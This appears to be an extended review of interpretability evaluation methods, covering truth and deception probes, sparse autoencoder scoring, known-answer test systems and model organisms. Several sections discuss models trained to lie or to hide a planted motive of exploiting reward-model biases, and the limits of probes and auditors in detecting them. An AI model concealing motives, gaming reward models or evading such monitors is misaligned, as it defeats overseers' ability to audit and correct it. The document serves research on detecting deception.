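Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this objective doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h. Both terms are then exactly zero, so this probe scores as well as a perfect truth probe. A linear probe might not be able to read the number of letters from real activations, so the property it finds depends on which ones stand out in those activations.

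In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with the language model Chinchilla, CCS normally separated positive from negative film reviews. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. This is a serious problem for lie detection, because a model may represent many people's beliefs, and a consistent set of beliefs needn't be the model's own.

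Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested such a probe alongside CCS, and both failed to generalize "in very basic ways". The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their shorter post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Plain facts can't show whether a probe tracks truth or "most people would agree with this", since the two almost always coincide.

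### Recent truth and deception probes

Truth and deception probes can pick up writing style and scenarios about deception (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026), in addition to negation and text probability. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures on role-play.

A perfect score can be a sign that a probe has learned something other than the intended feature. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a probe trained on lies about history and tested on geography and science. But all the lies came from prompts beginning "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Testing on new topics couldn't rule this out, because the template stayed the same.

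*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested more varied data on Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. Probes trained on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, didn't transfer to those five. Probes for what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying didn't either, scoring about 0.28, which means they mostly ranked false statements above true ones. Truth and sycophantic lying were more closely aligned in models that hadn't yet been trained to chat, so later training can break a probe that used to work. The paper also notes that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, since the probes may have missed it.

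There is some evidence for such a direction. Poulis and colleagues describe earlier work in which truth probes transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements, but less well to harder question sets such as MMLU and TriviaQA. In their own tests, transfer got significantly worse when a model needed a few more steps to work out whether a statement was true. Simple facts therefore seem to be an easy case for truth probes, much as curves were for feature visualization.

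Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false.

### Can a probe be useful anyway?

Defenders of probes reply that a probe can detect lies without correctly identifying what the network represents, as long as it picks up a signal that accompanies lies in the situations where people use it. On this view, the criticisms of probing count against claims about the network's inner workings, but a lie detector should be judged by how many lies it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

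This is a fair reply when researchers have labelled examples of the behaviour they expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, instead of a single probe for all of them.

The reply is weaker for lies that nobody has seen before, because nobody can check that the signal still accompanies them. In Cooney's tests, detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but activation-based detectors didn't keep that success on the models trained to lie. Cooney thinks the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools, but not for confident claims about when a model is lying.

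## Whether sparse autoencoder scores separate real features from artefacts

Researchers who train a probe choose the property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns tens of thousands of unlabelled directions. Because researchers don't know the network's true features, they judge these directions by substitute scores. A high score is good evidence that an SAE has found the true features only if an SAE that missed them would score badly.

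### How the scores work

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's version of it and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than always returning the average scores 0.

To score a feature's interpretability, one language model reads the passages that activate the feature most and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues gave the first model up to 15 passages and tested the second on 100, half of which activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. A low score may result from a poor description rather than a poor feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* leaves out the description to try to avoid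 this problem.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as whether a review is positive. The researcher finds the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a probe on that feature alone. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether features can change one fact without disturbing others. The researcher trains a selector to choose some of the features at the word "Paris", then replaces their strengths with those from "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, because it would leave all the facts unchanged.

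### A dictionary with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. For such directions, mutual coherence typically guarantees a unique decomposition only when one direction is active, far fewer than the 20 used here. The researchers gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

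The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps exactly 20 features active for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per activation across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges its dictionary in nested groups.

In the simpler setting, where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any entry in the learned dictionary.

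In the harder setting, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

The variance explained can be high because the most common directions account for most of the activity. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's 43% is therefore less of a failure than it sounds. A direction that is active a few times in a million examples adds so little to the average error that training puts hardly any pressure on the autoencoder to learn it. But these rare directions could include the features researchers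 most want to find, such as one for deception.

TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that SAEs can recover true features far beyond the coherence guarantee when the data really are sparse sums. The other designs failed on the same data, which shows that explained variance can't be used to determine whether an SAE has recovered the true features. Real features tend to occur together, but the artificial ones didn't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.64 when 20 features were active, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

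### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed or restricted one part at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder learns normally.
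- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting each feature, and learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and lets them move, as long as each keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
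|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison of interpretability, a baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Descriptions of baseline features included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look like a discovery in an ordinary SAE.

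The headline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, with three runs of each version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's word "match" is therefore too strong, although the gaps in probing are small enough that a researcher who saw 0.69 without a baseline would probably have been satisfied.

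It also matters which part of the SAE is random, because probing and interpretability scores use only the feature strengths, which come from the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random features can score well. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen decoder does show that a feature can have a convincing label even when its direction is meaningless, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the label when steering the model along that direction.

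A common objection to the soft-frozen baseline is that its directions aren't really random. Korznikov and colleagues answer that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 directions could get within a similarity of 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a direction can be useful without getting so close. Any direction d with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r has the form

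d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is at right angles to r and training can choose it freely. A random r is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so u can point almost straight at that feature. The similarity between d and the feature is then about 0.6, compared with roughly 0.02 for a typical random direction.

The researchers also tried tighter limits. With a limit of 0.95, the free part of each direction shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.31, and the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.68. When directions are drawn from the same random distribution and fully frozen, the score is 0.56. A small learned part seems to account for much of the gain over fully frozen directions, so the soft-frozen result is weak evidence that editing works with random features. The result does show that a high editing score doesn't require directions that closely match the network's own.

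Editing scores can't show whether the SAEs found real features at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs score 0.51 and 0.53, about what an edit that did nothing should get, and nearly all the baselines score between 0.48 and 0.52. The baselines score close to the trained SAEs at these layers because the trained SAEs barely pass the test either.

TopK's recovery was near-perfect on artificial data, but this made no visible difference on real activations, where its frozen versions also stayed close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the artificial setup. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the scores can't detect a false dictionary and so can't show that TopK's is false. They are more careful about SAEs in general, describing their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on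 SAEs themselves.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more drastic check randomizes the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on the same models before any training, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In one version they kept the trained token vectors and randomized everything else.

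The researchers also needed an example that should fail, so they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's vector. The same token therefore had a different vector every time it appeared.

The interpretability scores came from a language model, which described 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether markers in new passages highlighted the tokens that activated each feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise version stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks. Another common score measures how well the model predicts the next token from the SAE's reconstruction. It can't help compare the two because a random network predicts badly with or without an SAE.

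In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Earlier work at Anthropic also found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The check therefore worked in the small network where researchers first tried it but failed in larger ones, as sceptics of transfer would expect.

The SAEs may still have described the random networks correctly. Text is sparse because any particular word is rare, and random layers may preserve this sparsity or increase it. Heap and colleagues show with a toy network that either can happen but don't establish which does. In either case, a feature that fires on the word "river" can be a true description of a random network, and it gets a high score because it is easy to describe.

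To see whether features went beyond single words, the researchers measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. This measure did separate the networks:

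| Network | Interpretability score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | Similar to trained in large models | Lower, with no rise at depth |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

Token identity is an early feature, and an SAE can get a good interpretability score in a deep layer by finding only token identities that earlier layers passed along. The average score doesn't distinguish such an SAE from one that finds deep features. But the rise in entropy shows that SAEs on trained networks find something in later layers that random networks lack.

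High entropy together with a good description score is a better sign of a deep feature than high entropy alone, because features in the noise version also fire on many tokens, but for no describable reason. The combination could still miss some of the features people care about. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the truth of a statement seemed to be stored at the full stop, and a feature that fired only on full stops after false statements would have an entropy of 0. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness.

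### Do the scores fall with depth?

If SAEs worked less well on deep features, we would expect reliable scores to fall in deeper layers. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this in the image model DINOv2 using photographs of birds. They cut each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption every piece. A language model then described each feature from the captions and predicted its activity on new pieces. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.

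| Layer | Description score with SAE | Description score for raw units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Final | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more interpretable, since the highest score comes before the final layer. But the score doesn't fall steadily, and the second layer scores no higher than the eighth. The captioning model was also prompted to describe texture, shapes and colours, which suits early features. A feature for a particular species could get a low score because the captions never mention species. One network and one set of photographs are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

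SAEs can appear to improve or worsen with depth depending on the score. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored higher at layer 19 than at layer 12 on probing (0.81 versus 0.72) and explained variance (0.89 versus 0.85), but lower on editing (0.51 versus 0.72). They also compared trained and random features in CLIP by looking at the images that activated them. Some trained features were clearer at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

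The scores don't agree across dictionaries either. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, and found no strong correlation between the description score and any of the other measures. Their TopK SAEs explained at least 90% of the variance in every case, but their description scores were only 0.02 to 0.16. Those SAEs kept 20% of their features active at once, which is not very sparse, so the result may have little bearing on TopK SAEs as other researchers use them.

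People roughly agreed with the description score in a small survey. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two features, branches and water, which are among the easiest to describe.

### Similar scores from different features

Another way to check an SAE is to compare its features between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B, using a strict definition of "shared". They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They did this once for encoder weights and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

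On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Runs shared fewer features when the dictionaries were larger and more when training was longer.

Many of the unshared features had good interpretability scores. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, but its nearest partner in the other run had a vague description and scored 0.56. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. An unshared feature may still be real, since each run may find a different subset of a large set of real features.

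Depth affected agreement between training runs less than sceptics would expect. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. If agreement were the test, SAEs would do worse near the input than in the middle layers, even though features near the input should be easiest to check.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the amount of training data instead of the random starting values. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. These are the shares of features that met the same strict definition at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

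| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU, the older design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Most of the usual scores changed far less. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was slightly worse than the reference, probing was about as good, and the interpretability score was higher in several settings. Two BatchTopK dictionaries can therefore get similar scores while sharing only one feature in fifty.

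The strict threshold overstates the disagreement. For 67% of features in the smallest BatchTopK run, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder still gave the same partner in the reference, although the similarity was usually below the threshold. But paired features can have quite different meanings. In one pair with medium similarity, a feature for medical topics such as cancer was matched to one for mathematical expressions and code.

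The interpretability score also depended on the training activations. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as different as possible instead of sampling at random, the score was higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. A researcher could therefore raise the score this way without finding more of the network's features.

### Testing the scores themselves

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The audit checked how much each score changes when recomputed for the same SAE with a different random seed, whether it tracks the ground truth on artificial data, and whether it can distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two scores that measure the effect of removing features linked to a concept failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends dropping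 them. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable score, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

Another way to test a score is to make explanations whose order of quality is known in advance. Kumar and Ahuja did this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, for methods that explain an image classifier's answer using several concepts, each assigned an importance. Their perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's last layer. They made a worse one by randomizing the importances, and an even worse one by randomizing the concepts as well.

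Two older measures ranked the explanations in the wrong order. One gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score, because its formula ignores importances. The other trains an extra network with about a million parameters to recover the classifier's answer from the concepts. This network reproduced the classifier's top answer for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the completely random one. As with a large probe, a good result may come from the extra network rather than the explanation.

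Kumar and Ahuja replaced these with a weighted sum that has no trained parts. Its error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.86 when the importances were random, and to 0.88 when the concepts were random too. For object classification, an SAE had the lowest error of seven methods, at 0.195. It reproduced the classifier's top answer for 99% of images, but was much less accurate about the probabilities of the other answers.

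The measure works only at the last layer, where the classifier's output is a weighted sum of what the layer contains. Later layers transform a middle layer's concepts non-linearly before they reach the output, so even a correct list of those concepts could fail the test.

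## Tests on networks whose inner workings are known

Nobody can look up what a middle layer of a natural network represents, so some researchers build or train systems for which they know the answer. Missing the answer in such a system counts against a method, but finding it matters for natural networks only as far as they resemble that system.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, so the simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores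 called registers. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation if they treated the chip as an animal and three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only one game happened to need while starting up, but a similar result in a brain might lead researchers to infer a "*Donkey Kong* cell".

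Tuning curves were misleading too. The researchers plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had clear curves, some with a single peak, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one part helps predict the activity of another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

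The method closest to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) described the activity of all the transistors as sums of a few patterns. Jonas and Kording compared these patterns with 25 signals of known purpose and found good matches for the chip's clock and for the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real variables, but they reveal almost nothing about how the chip fetches and carries out instructions. An interpretability researcher would probably still count the matches as a success.

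The test put the methods at a disadvantage because the chip only started each game and nobody played, so the researchers couldn't vary the input as they could with images of bars or curves. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A chip that people designed also differs from a network that learned its weights. Still, the methods produced plausible but misleading results even with complete data.

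### Programs built into transformers

A transformer can have an equally complete explanation if someone writes its weights from a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that does this. Suppose a program has to work out, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". One layer can write a 1 into a reserved part of the residual stream for each "x" and a 0 for any other letter. An attention head in the next layer then averages those numbers over all positions so far. After "a x b x", the last position holds

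(0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Both variables have a known meaning and a known place, so a researcher can check whether a method finds them.

Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones because each variable has its own part of the residual stream, which leaves no superposition for an SAE to undo. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks are less realistic than ordinary transformers and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

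*InterpBench* (2024) trains 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, which brings their weights closer to natural ones. During training, the researchers use activation patching on a component and reward the network when its output changes the way the program's output would if the matching variable were swapped. They also penalize the network when components outside the circuit affect the output. An earlier version of the training without this penalty failed to produce the intended circuits.

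Researchers can use the benchmark to rank methods for finding circuits, which nobody can do reliably on a natural network. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, found the true circuits much more accurately than methods that learn which parts to switch off. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

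*InterpBench* is meant as a minimum standard, on the grounds that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on leading models. That is reasonable, but passing is weaker evidence than failing, because each network has only one circuit, whereas a language model has many, and the same neurons may take part in several of them.

### Game boards that the network never sees

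In the previous examples, someone chose which variables the network would use. Networks that learn board games have to find their own variables, but researchers can still check those variables against the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The lists don't include the board positions, but anyone can work out what is on each of the 64 squares by replaying the game.

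Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong. The network therefore seemed to store the board non-linearly. Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

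To see why this helps, let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then

m = c × t, and therefore c = m × t.

If the network stores m along one direction and t along another, a probe has to multiply the two to recover the colour. A weighted sum can't do this, for the same reason that a simple readout in the brain can't compute "exactly one of the two". A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, so its success was weak evidence of how the network stored the board.

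The "mine or yours" code also suits the task, because the network can use the same rules whichever side moves next.

The researchers knew exactly what was on the board and still misidentified the network's variables. They could correct the mistake because there are only a few natural ways to describe a disc. There are many more ways to describe a feature such as "this statement is false", and the network may use one that nobody has a word for.

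The Othello results also suggest that depth is less of an obstacle than sceptics suppose. The board state has every advantage that edges and tokens have except a short path from the input, since a disc placed early may flip many times. Linear probes still worked once researchers used the right labels. However, a short program can work out the board exactly from the moves, and no such program exists for falsehood or an intent to deceive.

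*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, used chess and Othello networks to score SAEs. The researchers listed properties of the board, such as a knight on a certain square, and looked for the SAE feature that best detected each one. The score for a feature is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the feature's firings that are correct and R is the share of the property's occurrences that it catches. A feature that fires only when there is a knight on the square, but misses half of those cases, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. One overall score averages the best F1 for each property. Another takes only the features that are almost always right when they fire and measures how much of the board they recover together.

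SAEs did much better on both scores for trained networks than for random ones, so the scores passed a check that interpretability scores for large language models have failed. But the SAEs did worse than linear probes trained on the same properties, which means the activations contained information about the board that the SAEs had missed or spread over many features. A feature could also get a low score because it detected something useful that the researchers hadn't put on their list.

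Othello networks are still a standard test case. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses one to study how to detect illegal moves.

### Features that skip some of their own examples

A language model receives "snake" as a token number, without its letters, and has to learn from text that the word starts with S. Researchers can look up the right answer for every token in the vocabulary list. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues used these known answers to test SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 directions each, trained on Google's Gemma models.

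The first test measured how many SAE features it takes to recognize a word's first letter. A probe for words starting with N worked about as well with one feature as with two. For L, adding a second feature raised the F1 score sharply, so the SAE had split the letter between at least two features. Splitting is fairly harmless if the pieces make sense, for example if one covers uppercase and the other lowercase.

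The researchers also found a more serious problem, which they call feature absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on most such words but, for no obvious reason, doesn't fire on a few. On those words, a more specific feature represents the information about the letter instead.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the activation for "snake" is s + k, where s is the network's direction for "starts with S" and k is its direction for snakes. Let both have length 1 and be at right angles. The SAE can learn either of two dictionaries:

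| Directions in the dictionary | How it writes "snake" | Active features | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and k | 1 × s + 1 × k | 2 | 2 |
| s and d = (s + k)/√2 | √2 × d | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct "snake" perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. It does not increase the loss on other inputs, because "snake" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to represent k without s. In the second dictionary, the feature for s fires on "sun" and "stone" but not on "snake". Someone who read its strongest examples would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect that it misses some words that start with S.

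Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. Researchers often want width and sparsity, because wider SAEs have room for more specific features and sparser ones are easier to read.

The first letter is an early feature because the token alone determines it, so this result is evidence against the claim that SAEs give right answers wherever anyone can check them. Absorption can also affect abstract features, since it can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S", and many abstract features are related in this way. For example, a lie about a price is a kind of lie, so a feature labelled "lie" might fail to activate on lies about prices. Such exceptions would be harder to find than those for first letters, because researchers can check every token in the vocabulary but have no complete list of lies.

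### A motive planted by training

To test methods on something more like deception, researchers train a language model to behave unusually and see whether others can find out what they did. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

The most elaborate example is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model in the game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, got its hidden motive. The model first learned from made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice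 to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why.

To win the auditing game, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models. Noticing that it added chocolate to recipes wasn't enough. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

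SAEs helped some of the auditors, but success depended on the data the SAE was trained on. In later work, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the made-up documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first SAE may have served largely as a way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would help much less with a natural motive, which may not come from any particular set of documents.

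The game also provides less ground truth than a compiled program or an Othello board. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not which activations represent the motive, or whether any single feature does. If an auditor finds nothing in a layer, the method may have failed or the layer may not represent the motive.

### The same habit trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that a method's success on planted behaviours depends a great deal on how the behaviours were planted. It shouldn't depend much on this if planted behaviours are a fair test.

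The researchers trained three harmless habits into two small language models, each with about a billion parameters. The habits were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines when discussing military matters. The researchers used seven training methods. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that mentioned the habit indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers, known as preference data. In one of the seven methods, the researchers built the habit into the preference data from the model's original training, to imitate how a habit might arise naturally.

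They also trained "student" models, which learned a habit by imitating the answers of a "teacher" model that already had it. The teacher and student always came from different model families.

A strong habit may be easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. For example, the main submarine models based on OLMo mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military prompts. The researchers then applied four interpretability methods.

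One method was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave the oracles activations from prompts that had nothing to do with the habits. These are the average shares of tests in which an auditor using an oracle identified the habit:

| How the model got its habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
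| Habit built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preference data | 5.6% |

The researchers suspect that direct training is easy to detect partly because it uses texts written in an unnatural style. A student learns from ordinary-looking answers, so it may not pick up that style. If they are right, a method that does well on a standard model organism may be detecting traces of the training instead of the behaviour.

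No simple rule predicted which models' habits would be hard to find. Many researchers mix unrelated texts into the training data to make a model organism more realistic. This made the habit harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed between habits and between the two models. Shuffling the training examples changed little, so their random order doesn't explain the differences.

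Auditors also had advantages in these tests that they would often lack in practice. The best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the same model before it learned the habit, and a developer may not have that earlier version. The scores are also the best from two or three layers, and a researcher looking for an unknown behaviour wouldn't know which layer to rely on.

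The low scores may exaggerate the oracles' weakness, though. A model that favours Italian food need not represent it while answering an unrelated question. Direct training may make a habit detectable even on unrelated prompts, but a more natural habit may be active only when it is relevant, in which case an oracle that finds nothing on other prompts may be right. Testing on prompts that trigger the habit would avoid this problem, but the habit might then be obvious from the text.

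### Training a model to read activations

Activation oracles offer another use for known answers, which is to train the method as well as test it. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

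new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers the question in words. It learns from about a million examples, whose answers all come from the text that produced the activations. Some questions are about the instructions at the start of a conversation, and others are about whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In about 600,000 examples, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activation.

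The researchers hope that an oracle trained to report information in the text will also report information that the text doesn't contain. This relies on the same inference as going from early features to deep ones, except that the method itself was trained on the easy cases.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability method. On models that follow coded instructions and keep them secret, it was right 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracle had never been trained on activations from models with secrets. They also report that oracles often guess wrongly and tend to answer even when they have little information.

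A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a description and back, doesn't need questions. The describer is a copy of the language model and produces nonsense without training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

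The descriptions contained many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly the same throughout training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a source that isn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. The researchers use these two patterns as rules when they read descriptions of what a model is thinking. But they could test the rules only on claims about the text, so using them on claims about a model's thoughts assumes that the rules transfer.

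Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, is more cautious, and writes in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

### Reading the network or reading the text?

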